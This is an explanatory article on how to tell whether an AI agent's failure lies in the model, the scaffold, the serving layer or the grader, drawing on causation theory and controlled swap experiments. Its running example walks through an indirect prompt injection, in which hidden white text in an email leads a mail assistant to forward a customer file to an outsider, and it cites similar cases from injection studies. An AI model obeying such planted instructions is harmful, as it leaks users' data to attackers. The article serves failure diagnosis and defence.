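# Attributing AI Agent Failures to the Model or to the Scaffold

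## Models, scaffolds and agent failures

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching files, running commands or sending messages, over many steps with little supervision. The model itself only takes in and returns text, so a separate program, the scaffold, reads its output, carries out the actions it requests and reports the results back to it. Many engineers and researchers call this program the harness. A few use both words, with "scaffold" for what exists before a run starts, such as instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" for the software that then runs the agent. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) drop the distinction in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, because agents keep rebuilding the supposedly fixed part as they work.

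When an agent leaks a customer's data or fails to fix a bug, the fault may lie in the model, the scaffold, or the way the two fit together. This matters because different organisations often own the model and the scaffold. A provider trains the model and sells access to it. An integrator puts the model into a scaffold and sells the result as a product, usually with no power to change the model. Some companies do both, including OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, and Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. It is not possible to tell from a bad result alone whether to repair the model or the scaffold. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold working together.

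### The agent loop

Take a hypothetical mail assistant, which an integrator has built on another company's model. A user asks it to summarise the inbox. The run then goes round a loop:

1. The scaffold builds a context, which is all the text the model will receive on this call. It contains the integrator's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and whatever has happened so far.
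2. The model returns a proposal. At the start of this run, it proposes a call to the tool that fetches unread mail.
3. The scaffold checks the proposal. It may ask whether the tool exists, whether the arguments make sense and whether the action needs the user's permission. If the proposal passes, the scaffold executes it.
4. The scaffold adds the result, here the text of the messages, to the context and calls the model again.

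The loop normally ends when the model returns text without a tool call, in this case the summary. The trace is the record of the whole run, including its contexts, model outputs, tool calls and results.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, followed by the latest tool call and its output. Codex's requests are stateless, so the model has access only to the earlier steps that the scaffold resends. When a long run approaches the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, and the model loses any details left out of it.

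In steps 2 and 3, the model emits a structured request and other software runs the operation. Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, states that "the model never runs anything on its own". Joshi (2026) applies this separation to security in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, treating the model as untrusted and its reply as "a request, not a decision".

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, put the loop into symbols. They write the agent that pairs model $m$ with scaffold $h$ as $H_h[M_m]$. At step $t$ the environment (here the mailbox) gives off a raw signal $x_t$, and the scaffold holds a working memory $\mu_t$ of what it has kept from earlier steps. The scaffold first turns the raw signal into an observation $o_t$:

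$$o_t = \mathrm{Observe}_h(x_t, \mu_t)$$

It then combines the user's goal $g$, the observations so far and its working memory into a context $c_t$:

$$c_t = \mathrm{Context}_h(g, o_{\le t}, \mu_t)$$

From this context the model generates a proposal $y_t$:

$$y_t \sim M_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

The scaffold then determines which actions to execute, and one proposal can lead to several actions or none. An executed action $a_t$ changes the environment.

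The model is called only once in this process, and its only input is the context $c_t$. A bad proposal may therefore be a reasonable response to a context that the scaffold assembled badly. The difference between the proposal $y_t$ and the action $a_t$ matters just as much for assigning blame, because a dangerous proposal to forward files has no effect until the scaffold acts on it.

### The parts of the scaffold

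Zhang and colleagues divide the scaffold into six interfaces. The right-hand column applies them to the mail assistant.

| Interface | What it does | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Turns raw signals into input the model can use | Extracts sender, subject and body from each email |
| Context | Selects and formats instructions, history, tool descriptions and memory | Places the emails after the user's request |
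| Control | Coordinates model calls, retries, recovery, delegation and stopping | Tries again when the mail server times out |
| Action | Maps the model's proposals to real operations | Turns a proposed "send" into an outgoing email |
| Memory update | Stores working memory and files between steps | Notes which messages it has already covered |
| Governance | Enforces permissions, budgets, validation and the final handover | Decides whether a send needs the user's approval |

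Other researchers divide it differently. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists nearly the same six components, but with "verification" instead of governance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, use seven layers, including observability, meaning the logs used to diagnose failures later. Gertler and colleagues list eight components.

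What each scheme groups together matters more than how many categories it has. Gertler and colleagues separate permissions (what the agent may do without asking) from the sandbox (the technical barrier around the agent's processes) because the two fail independently. An agent can destroy the wrong files inside a working sandbox, and no approval rule can contain a process that has escaped its sandbox. An engineer told only that "the security layer" failed wouldn't know which of the two to repair.

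Written guidance differs from enforced rules, though the difference is easy to miss when reading a trace. If the integrator writes "never forward customer files" into the assistant's instructions, that sentence is just more context, and its effect depends on the model's compliance. A check in the scaffold's code that blocks the send works whatever the model proposes, but both look like "a rule against forwarding" in a product description.

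### The environment, the grader and the serving layer

Some failures start in the environment rather than in the model or the scaffold. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, websites, mailboxes and databases, together with the machines that hold them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment in which engineers ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on the same command-line tasks and varied only the computing resources. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of runs under strict limits, where the system killed any container that exceeded its allocation, and 0.5% of runs with no cap. Most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limits would have failed anyway, so a crash in the trace is weak evidence that the crash caused the agent to fail.

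The grader is the test, program or human judge that decides whether a run counts as a failure. A good grader checks what the agent did, not just what it reported. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent says a flight is booked, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. Graders also make mistakes, and the resulting failures shouldn't be blamed on the model or the scaffold. On one flight-booking problem, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the test marked it as a failure. Some tasks in the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests looked for it in only one location.

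The term "harness" can be confusing because engineers also use "evaluation harness" for the software that hands out test tasks and scores the answers. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) distinguishes the two by when they work, with the agent's scaffold working during the task and the evaluation software afterwards. This is a fair rule of thumb, although Anthropic describes the evaluation software as also supplying instructions and tools before the run begins.

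The serving layer, the machines and software that host the model and answer requests to it, sits between the scaffold and the trained model. Poor hosting can make the same model give worse answers. The research organisation Epoch AI sent identical questions to the same open models through different hosting companies. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* reports replies that broke off early and length limits below the advertised ones. In one case, a setting for how hard the model should reason did not reach Amazon's service, and all three levels performed the same.

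To a user, serving faults and scaffold faults both look like the model has got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed a decline in Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to three serving bugs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced similar complaints in spring 2026 to changes in the scaffold and found the serving layer unaffected.

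### Where the boundary is a convention

An integrator rarely controls the whole scaffold. In Bolin's account of Codex, the program on the user's machine supplies the tools and instructions, but OpenAI's server supplies the system message, which has the highest priority of anything in the prompt. Similarly, when a developer switches on tools, Anthropic's servers add a special prompt, which is 286 tokens (words or pieces of words) long for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. This text functions as part of the scaffold because it is part of the context, but the integrator cannot edit it.

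Hosted tools move more of the scaffold to the provider. If an integrator enables Anthropic's web search, Anthropic's servers run a loop in which the model can search, read the results and search again before the integrator's software receives anything. The server limits the number of iterations and, if the loop reaches that limit, returns an unfinished turn for the integrator to resume. Integrators who don't handle this case will show their users an incomplete answer. Providers can also shorten long conversation histories. Bolin describes an OpenAI service that returns the condensed conversation partly in encrypted form, so an integrator investigating a failure cannot read everything the model was given.

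A hidden prompt or a hosted search functions as part of the scaffold, even though the provider controls it. When diagnosing a failure, it is better to classify components by function, because a hidden prompt can cause a good model to make mistakes in the same way as a visible one. Control matters later, when somebody has to make the fix. A third company may have that control. For example, Codex sandboxes its own command-line tool, but tools that users connect from outside servers have to enforce their own safeguards.

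Training also blurs the line between model and scaffold. Anthropic publishes fixed formats for a few common tools, such as running commands and editing files, and trains Claude on thousands of successful runs that use them. As a result, Claude calls these tools more reliably than an integrator's own versions. If the model then makes an error calling the integrator's version, the error can reasonably be described as either a weakness of the model or a poor choice by the integrator. For this reason, Gertler and colleagues, who concede that the boundary "is not always sharp", recommend recording the exact model version along with the scaffold. Where the boundary falls is also largely a matter of convention. Gertler and colleagues list time and resource limits under the scaffold, while Anthropic varied such limits in its memory experiment and described the scaffold as unchanged. The boundary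 is even harder to draw when agents edit their own scaffolds during a run.

### Kinds of failure

The simplest kind of failure is an unsolved task. For example, the mail assistant finishes and returns a tidy summary that leaves out the only important message.

A run can also end abnormally. Joshi, who built a desktop scaffold and tested ten others by hand, lists the ways a turn can end without finishing: the user presses Stop, the run reaches its step limit or spending cap, a safety check halts it, the reply hits a length limit, or something breaks. Unless the scaffold records why a turn ended, one that was cut short looks the same afterwards as one that finished.

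Zhang and colleagues measure whether a run finished cleanly separately from whether it succeeded. They count a run as clean, $U = 1$, only if it terminated normally ($N = 1$) and left something the grader could evaluate ($V = 1$), so that $U = N \times V$, regardless of whether the result was correct. An agent that stops abnormally after doing most of the work can therefore still earn credit. A clean run can also be useless; one pairing in their experiments completed every run cleanly on a benchmark of office work and scored about 12 out of 100. Abnormal endings suggest problems with timeouts, recovery or the model's use of the interface, while a low score after a clean run suggests problems with the planning or individual actions.

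Both measures can miss a harmful action, because an agent may do its task properly and stop normally but cause damage along the way. Sometimes an attacker is involved, as in the mail assistant's case, and sometimes not, as when an agent deletes files nobody asked it to touch.

Suppose an outsider's message in the inbox contains a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward a customer file to the outsider's address. The scaffold extracts the text and places it in the context as an ordinary tool result, without marking it as untrusted. The model proposes a call to the send tool, with the file attached and the outsider as recipient. The send tool accepts any recipient, so the email goes out. The model then writes an accurate summary of the inbox and the run ends normally, so a grader that reads only the summary will pass the run.

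Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. The example is hypothetical, but it works the way these attacks ordinarily do. In *LivePI* (2026), a test of working agents, researchers emailed malicious instructions to a mailbox that the agent OpenClaw monitored. The user had only asked the agent to check the five most recent emails and reply, and the attacker's text reached the model as a tool result. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a defence that tracks where each part of a proposed action came from. In one of its worked cases, a user asks the agent to forward a colleague's notes to a named person, but the agent proposes sending the email to an address that appears only in a retrieved message.

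The mail assistant's model and scaffold were both partly at fault. The model followed an instruction in a text it was supposed to summarise. The scaffold passed on a stranger's words unmarked, although Joshi's checklist includes a rule to fence off outside text as data (a rule that Joshi's own scaffold did not yet satisfy). The send tool also accepted an unknown address. Chen and colleagues list weakly validated tool parameters among the typical flaws of scaffolds, along with permission checks too weak for high-impact actions. The file would have stayed inside the company if the model had ignored the instruction or if the send tool had refused unknown addresses. Marking the message as untrusted might also have been enough, depending on how this particular model handles such a mark.

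## What it means to say the model or the scaffold caused a failure

People who ask whose fault a failure was may want to know what caused it, which change would best prevent it, or who is accountable for it. These questions have different answers for the mail assistant. The leak happened because the model followed the hidden instruction and the send tool accepted an unknown address. The best fix is probably to restrict the send tool to a list of approved recipients, because the integrator can do that without changing the model. Those accountable might include the attacker and whoever at the integrator approved an unrestricted send tool, though legal liability follows separate rules.

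Readers can easily mistake a diagnosis that answers one of these questions for an answer to another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists 20 ways in which teams of agents fail and suggests where to intervene against each. In one of them, an agent is refused when it tries one route to a tool and wrongly concludes that it lacks the ability altogether. The model seems to have made the faulty inference, but the paper suggests intervening in the scaffold.

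Responsibility also depends on duties and knowledge, which no experiment on the agent can reveal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) separates the component that introduced an error from those that passed it on, the one that detected it, and any that had both the information and the duty to stop it. A checker that nobody assigned to look for outdated interfaces isn't responsible for missing one just because it could have caught it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) makes blame depend on knowledge. A doctor whose prescription kills a patient caused the death, but may not be to blame if the doctor didn't know about the side effect. Legal arguments often depend on what the doctor should have known. An integrator would struggle to argue today that hidden instructions in an email were unforeseeable.

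### The but-for test

Under the usual legal test, something is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, the model's obedience and the open send tool were both causes of the mail assistant's leak.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may leak the file on one run and not on the next. Requiring that the leak would not have happened without the cause is therefore too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a weaker condition proposed by the philosopher David Lewis, under which an event depends on a cause if the event would have been much less likely without it. For example, if someone turns up a dial that makes a bomb more likely to explode, and it explodes, they have caused the explosion even though the bomb might have gone off anyway.

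For an agent that runs model $m$ in scaffold $h$, let $P(F \mid m, h)$ be the probability of failure $F$ on a given task. The effect of the model, compared with a replacement $m'$, is

$$\Delta_{\text{model}} = P(F \mid m, h) - P(F \mid m', h)$$

and the effect of the scaffold, compared with a replacement $h'$, is

$$\Delta_{\text{scaffold}} = P(F \mid m, h) - P(F \mid m, h')$$

A positive value means that the original part made failure more likely than the replacement would have.

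### Why the replacement needs a name

Nobody can delete the model and watch what the agent does without it. The comparison has to be with some other model, and the verdict depends on which one. Suppose the mail assistant leaks the file at these (invented) rates:

| | Open send tool | Approved recipients only |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (the original) | 40% | 1% |
| Model B | 5% | 1% |
| Model C | 60% | 1% |

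With the open send tool, using model A instead of model B raises the leak rate by 35 percentage points, while using it instead of model C lowers the rate by 20 points. With the approved list, the choice of model makes no difference to the leak rate. "Model A caused the leaks" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the comparison model and the scaffold.

Philosophers have found that everyday causal claims also depend on an unstated comparison. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. Stealing the cake caused her illness if the alternative was leaving without it, but not if the alternative was paying for it. Similarly, Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, notes that "What causes influenza?" could mean what separates people who catch influenza from everyone else,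 or what separates them from other people exposed to the virus. The difference between agents that leak and agents that don't may be the model if they all have an open send tool, but it is the send tool if they all run model A.

When the aim is repair, the sensible comparison is with something the integrator could actually install. Assigning responsibility requires a comparison with what the provider or integrator ought to have supplied, and someone has to defend that standard. Scaffold faults are often omissions, such as a missing check, and almost anyone could have supplied what was missing. Similarly, if a gardener lets someone's flowers die, the flowers would also have lived if the Queen had watered them. Most people name only the gardener as the cause, because watering them was the gardener's job.

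The choice of comparison also affects calculations that look exact. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, simulated payment problems in which messages between financial systems arrived late, twice or not at all. The agents were fixed programs rather than language models, so Sharma could replay each episode exactly with a message restored. Let $L_{\text{actual}}$ be what an agent lost, $L_{\text{repaired}}$ what it would have lost with every message repaired, and $L_{\text{best}}$ what the best available agent without inside information would have lost in that repaired world. Then

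$$L_{\text{actual}} = (L_{\text{actual}} - L_{\text{repaired}}) + (L_{\text{repaired}} - L_{\text{best}}) + L_{\text{best}}$$

The first bracket is the part of the loss due to the infrastructure, and the second is the part due to the agent. The remainder is what even the best agent would have lost.

The three terms always add up to the loss, but choosing a stronger agent to set $L_{\text{best}}$ would shift some of that loss from the remainder to the agent's term, even though the failed episode was the same. The infrastructure term can also be negative. One agent shipped goods at the first sign of payment, and on balance it did better with the faults than without them because a missing message sometimes kept it from acting.

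### Two faults at once

The mail assistant's leak required both a model that followed the instruction and an unrestricted send tool, so a safeguard on either one would have prevented it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses the same structure, using a forest fire that takes both lightning and a dropped match. Removing either one prevents the whole fire, so each passes the but-for test and counts as a cause. For the same reason, their effects add up to more than 100%.

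Mackie's account explains how an expert can truthfully name just one of them. When investigators blame a house fire on a short circuit, they know that the short circuit also needed flammable material nearby, and that the fire could have started in other ways. They mean that the short circuit was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. The model's obedience and the open send tool are both INUS conditions of the leak, so "the model caused it" and "the scaffold caused it" can both be true.

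Overdetermined failures are harder to attribute. Suppose the model obeys the hidden instruction, and a separate bug in the scaffold attaches the same customer file to every automatic reply, including the one to the outsider. Either fault alone is enough to leak the file, so fixing only one would not prevent the leak. Neither fault therefore passes the but-for test, and an investigator who relied only on that test would clear both.

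Halpern and Pearl (2000), in *Causes and Explanations*, handle this by running the test under a contingency, in which other facts may be changed. Without the attachment bug, the leak would have depended on the model, so the model's obedience is a cause, and the same reasoning makes the bug a cause. Under Halpern's 2015 revision, an investigator may only hold the other facts at their actual values, so the two faults together are the cause and each is only part of it. Mackie requires that no other sufficient condition was present, so neither fault would qualify by itself. A faulty software update would qualify if it caused both faults by introducing the bug and deleting a warning that had kept the model from obeying.

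Engineers may care more about how many things they have to fix than about which definition is right, and testing one repair at a time is a poor way to find out. Sharma planted known faults in 545 episodes. Repairing messages one at a time identified the cause in all 126 episodes where the failure required two faults together, but in none of the 70 where either fault was enough. Searching for the smallest set of messages whose joint repair removed the loss identified the cause in every case, with about 2.3 replays per episode. Among episodes with infrastructure losses but no planted faults, 5.6% were ones where every single-message repair scored zero. That figure is not an estimate for language-model agents, which Sharma did not test.

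Splitting the blame into percentages can hide the number of repairs. Sharma used Shapley values, which average what each repair contributes over every order of making the repairs. For two faults, with $v(S)$ as the loss removed by repairing the set $S$, the first fault's share is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{1\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\,]$$

If both faults were needed to cause the loss $L$, repairing either one removes all of it, and each fault's share is $\tfrac{1}{2}L + \tfrac{1}{2}(L-L) = L/2$. If either fault alone was enough, repairing only one removes none of the loss, and each fault's share is $0 + \tfrac{1}{2}L = L/2$. The shares are the same in both cases, even though the first takes one repair to fix and the second takes two.

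Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a measure that distinguishes failures that needed both faults from failures that either fault was enough to cause. A cause's degree of responsibility is $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that cause alone would change the outcome. Each fault scores 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. In an election won 11–0, each voter scores 1/6. Despite its name, the measure covers only causal dependence, not duty.

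### When one fault pre-empts another

Suppose the mail assistant's summary omits an important message because the scaffold cut that message from the context to save space. An engineer restores the message and reruns the agent, but the model still leaves it out of the summary. By the but-for test, the cut didn't cause the omission, because the summary omits the message either way. But the model can't have overlooked the message in the original run, because the message wasn't in its context.

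The standard philosophical example has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Halpern and Pearl get the intuitive answer, that Suzy's throw was the cause, by adding variables for whose rock actually hit. The same method works for the missing message. Let $T=1$ if the scaffold cuts the message, $W=1$ if the model is prone to overlook such messages, $O=1$ if it overlooks one that it has received, and $D=1$ if the summary omits it:

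$$O = W \land \lnot T, \qquad D = T \lor O$$

In the failed run, $T=1$, $W=1$, $O=0$ and $D=1$. Halpern's revised definition lets the investigator hold $O$ at its actual value of 0 and then set $T$ to 0. This changes $D$ to 0, so the cut was a cause. Setting $W$ to 0 leaves $D$ at 1 no matter which other variables are held at their actual values, so the model's weakness was not a cause of this failure.

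Mackie's own verdict was different. According to *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007), he held in a later book that an act does not cause an outcome if a backup would have produced it anyway. Strevens thinks Mackie's theory can still count such an act as a cause. A set of sufficient conditions doesn't have to mention the backup, and the cut was enough to explain the omission without any mention of the model's weakness.

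The answer is different again when the question is what to repair. Restoring the message fixes nothing unless someone also addresses the model's weakness, so an engineer who reads an accurate report that "the scaffold dropped the message" could make a repair that doesn't help.

These verdicts depend on which variables the investigator includes. Without $O$, the equations reduce to $D = T \lor W$, which looks like ordinary overdetermination. Halpern and Pearl accept that every verdict is relative to the choice of variables, and count this as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which description of the world is better. Leaving out the variable that caused the failure has worse effects. Sharma tested a method that could vary only the agent's actions, and it blamed the agent in all 365 episodes where the planted cause was a faulty message.

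These equations are deterministic, but a language model's replies to the same prompt can vary. Fenton-Glynn (2016) extends Halpern and Pearl's definition to probabilistic causes. Halpern's 2014 paper instead keeps the equations deterministic and puts unexplained variation into background variables. For an agent, these would include the random numbers used to choose each word.

### One failed run or a failure rate

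Philosophers distinguish type causation, which concerns general tendencies ("smoking causes lung cancer"), from actual causation, which concerns single cases ("David's smoking caused his cancer"). Likewise, "model A leaks files more often than model B in this scaffold" is a claim about a failure rate, and evidence for it may not explain why an assistant leaked a file on a particular occasion.

In a simple example, models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks, and each model's result on a given task never varies. If A fails 30 and B fails 10, B would have avoided at least 20 of A's failures and possibly all 30. If both fail 30, they may have failed the same tasks, or B may have passed every task that A failed. An investigator therefore learns almost nothing from the equal failure rates about whether B would have avoided a particular one of A's failures.

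Inferring a rate from a single run is no safer. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step in a failed run as responsible if at least one of $K$ proposed replacements leads to success once the later steps run again. The result depends on which replacements the investigator tries and how many. If the model's replies vary between replays, a replay can also succeed by chance. If 30% of replays would succeed with no correction at all, a step with three irrelevant replacements would still appear responsible with probability $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) partly guards against this by resampling a step under the same model and measuring how the whole distribution of outcomes shifts.

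*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) sets a stricter standard for claims that something earlier in a run caused the failure. The investigator should restore the agent to the same saved state and continue it with a history that differs only in the proposed cause. Many published failure labels don't meet this standard. For example, the HORIZON project used a language model to label the causes of failure in more than 3,100 runs without resuming any of them partway through.

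Even a well-controlled replay provides evidence about only one saved state. If deleting the hidden instruction from the mail assistant's context stops the leak in nearly every replay, the instruction very probably caused that leak. But the replays can't establish how often the assistant will leak files next month, because that also depends on how many such emails arrive.

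## Changing only the model or only the scaffold

A swap replaces the whole model or the whole scaffold, holds everything else fixed and compares the failure rates. It is the direct way to measure $\Delta_{\text{model}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{scaffold}}$. Unlike a replay of one run, it can indicate how often an agent would fail with a different model or scaffold. The hard part is holding everything else fixed. Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records on coding agents and concluded that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

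### Checks before any comparison

A broken grader can create a difference where none exists, so the grader needs to be checked first. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared coding agents on private programming tasks, using hidden tests to decide whether each patch (a proposed code change) was correct. Before any scored run, a reference solution had to pass each task's tests, the unmodified code had to fail them, and repeated grading had to give the same result. These checks caught one defective reference solution, but the first full round of grading still produced 85 errors because a disk had filled up, and Arjmandi regraded 114 suspect runs.

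A grader can also work with one scaffold and break with another. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks, the grader used one copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, and the scaffolds Pi and OpenCode gave the agent a different one. In 13 trials the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed. Those trials are poor evidence against the model or the patch.

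Files left over from an earlier run do similar harm, because the two sides of the comparison then start under different conditions. Arjmandi gave every run a fresh copy of the code in its own virtual machine. Even so, the study's OpenAI account ran out of credit, which caused 72 consecutive errors, all in runs of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own scaffold. In a table of results alone, that agent's performance would have seemed to collapse. Arjmandi relabelled the errors and repeated the runs.

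The serving layer can change between the two halves of an experiment. Anthropic's account of its 2025 serving bugs describes one that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, after a routine load-balancing change. Someone who tested one scaffold in mid-August and another on 31 August could have found a difference between two equally good scaffolds. Testing them through different hosts could have had the same effect, because the bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests through Google's cloud. The bad replies also came in clusters, because when a user's request went to the wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too.

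Arjmandi's software checked the identifier of the served model before each stage. This guards against a silent substitution, but it would not have caught Anthropic's bugs, which affected the right model on faulty servers. Asking a model about itself is even less reliable. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, gave three different dates for the end of its training data. A better safeguard is to alternate runs of the two configurations being compared and send both through the same host. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a comparison of lightweight coding agents, avoids outside hosts by running every model on a local server. Investigators who depend on a provider can check their run dates against its incident log, such as Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

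Scaffolds change over time too, and Anthropic traced the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 to three such changes. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but because of a bug the code kept clearing it on every later turn. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

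Anthropic's own tests missed all three at first. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from customers, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Outside the company, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. That was good evidence that its behaviour had changed, but a change to the model could have produced the same pattern.

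### How many runs a comparison needs

Chance alone can separate two equally good agents. Suppose one agent fails 50% of the time and another 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each side needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.01} \approx 385$$

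independent runs. Smaller differences are much more expensive, because the difference is squared in the denominator. Telling 50% from 53% takes about 4,350 runs per side, so it is not surprising that a modest test suite missed a drop of about that size in Claude Code. Running ten tasks 39 times each is no substitute for 385 independent runs, since runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

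Pairing reduces the number. The investigator runs both agents on the same tasks and compares the results task by task, so that a task which both pass or both fail adds no noise to the difference. If $D$ is the share of tasks on which their results differ and $\delta$ is the difference in failure rates, the number of tasks needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(D - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.10$ and unrelated results, $D$ is 0.5 and the comparison again needs 385 tasks. If the agents disagree on only 20% of tasks, about 150 are enough.

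Agents usually agree far more often than they would by chance, because some tasks are hard for all of them. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the task explained 32% of the variation in results, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which ran coding models in several scaffolds, found the same verdict in 67% to 90% of paired cases, so $D$ was between 0.10 and 0.33.

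In Arjmandi's results, each agent's solve rate on 80 tasks had a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. If the agents had attempted separate sets of tasks, the difference between two of them would have had a margin of about 14.5 points. Pairing the agents on the same tasks cut this to about 9 points in one comparison and 6 in the other. Without pairing, that precision would have required roughly three to seven times as many tasks.

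### What each swap can show

| | Changing the model | Changing the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fixed | Scaffold version, prompts, tool definitions and limits | Exact model version, reasoning effort and sampling settings |
| Keep the same on both sides | Tasks, starting files, grader, host and period of testing | Tasks, starting files, grader, host and period of testing |
| A sound conclusion | In this scaffold, on these tasks, model B fails less often than model A | With this model, on these tasks, scaffold Y fails less often than scaffold X |
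| An unsound conclusion | Model B is better in any scaffold | Scaffold Y is better for any model |

Reasoning effort appears in the table because it is easy to overlook. It affects the model's reasoning, but in Claude Code the scaffold sets the default and sends it with each request. Two scaffolds with different defaults run the same model at different effort levels. An investigator can set the same effort in both to compare the rest of the scaffold, or keep the defaults to compare the products as customers receive them. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they can give different results.

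Reco, a security company, put 39 models into the same agent, with the same tools, and ran 11,125 attack tests. The gap between the safest and the least safe model was more than twentyfold in this agent, but another scaffold could shrink it, as the list of approved recipients did for the mail assistant.

Replacing either the model or the scaffold can fix the same failure, as it does for the mail assistant's leak. An integrator who tried only one of these swaps would blame whichever part they replaced. If neither swap changes the failure rate, likely explanations include a faulty grader, a broken environment or a weakness that the replacements share with the originals.

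### Changes that come along with a swap

Few scaffolds suit all models equally. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code to each new model before release, and it added the 25-word limit because Claude Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. In later tests, the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for. An integrator who puts another company's model into a scaffold like this is testing it with prompts written to correct a different model's habits. A poor result would show that the model and scaffold fit together badly, but the model might do well with prompts written for it.

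Changing the scaffold can also change the tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants. All three were meant to have the same tools, but the simplest scaffold kept its original set, which included a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor instead. A difference in results between the simplest scaffold and the others could therefore come from the tools or from how each scaffold organises the work.

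A defect in how one provider's software packaged messages distorted Starace's results in two directions. It stopped about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's runs on the harder questions in the two more elaborate scaffolds. When those runs were counted as wrong answers, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds was 14 percentage points, and excluding them widened it to 28. On the easier questions, excluding the affected runs shrank the gap from 13 points to 3. Starace sensibly reports both versions, because crashes may be more common on long or difficult questions and excluding them can make a scaffold look too good.

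Protocol translation is another hidden change. Providers use different formats for tool calls and their results, so a scaffold built for one provider's models can work with another's only through a translation layer that rewrites every request and reply. If this layer garbles a tool call, the scaffold may receive only text, treat the task as finished and stop. The trace then looks as if the model stopped after one step, although the model may have proposed a good next action.

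### Vendors' scaffolds against a neutral one

Arjmandi tested the common belief that a model works best in its own vendor's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex SDK, and both also ran in deepagents, an open-source scaffold that works with many providers' models. Each of the four model-scaffold pairs attempted the same 80 tasks twice.

Neither vendor's scaffold had a clear advantage on average. Opus solved 48.8% of tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, a difference of −1.25 points (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +7.5). GPT-5.5 did 1.25 points better in OpenAI's scaffold (−4.4 to +6.9). These intervals are too wide to show that the scaffolds are equally good. The choice of tasks also matters, because Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 on which the two vendors' agents had disagreed in an earlier round. These made up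 30% of the final set but only 9.4% of the full collection.

The Opus average conceals opposite results for two types of task:

| Tasks for Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's scaffold | deepagents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 tasks from existing code repositories | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 points |
| 19 programming-contest problems | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 points |

When Arjmandi shuffled the task labels at random, a contrast this large appeared only about three times in a thousand. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and the calculation doesn't account for other splits that could have looked just as interesting. GPT-5.5's results add little evidence, because it solved every contest problem in both scaffolds. The reversal is a good reason to run a new experiment with more contest problems. Until then, an integrator whose product mostly repairs existing code shouldn't choose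 a scaffold based on the overall average.

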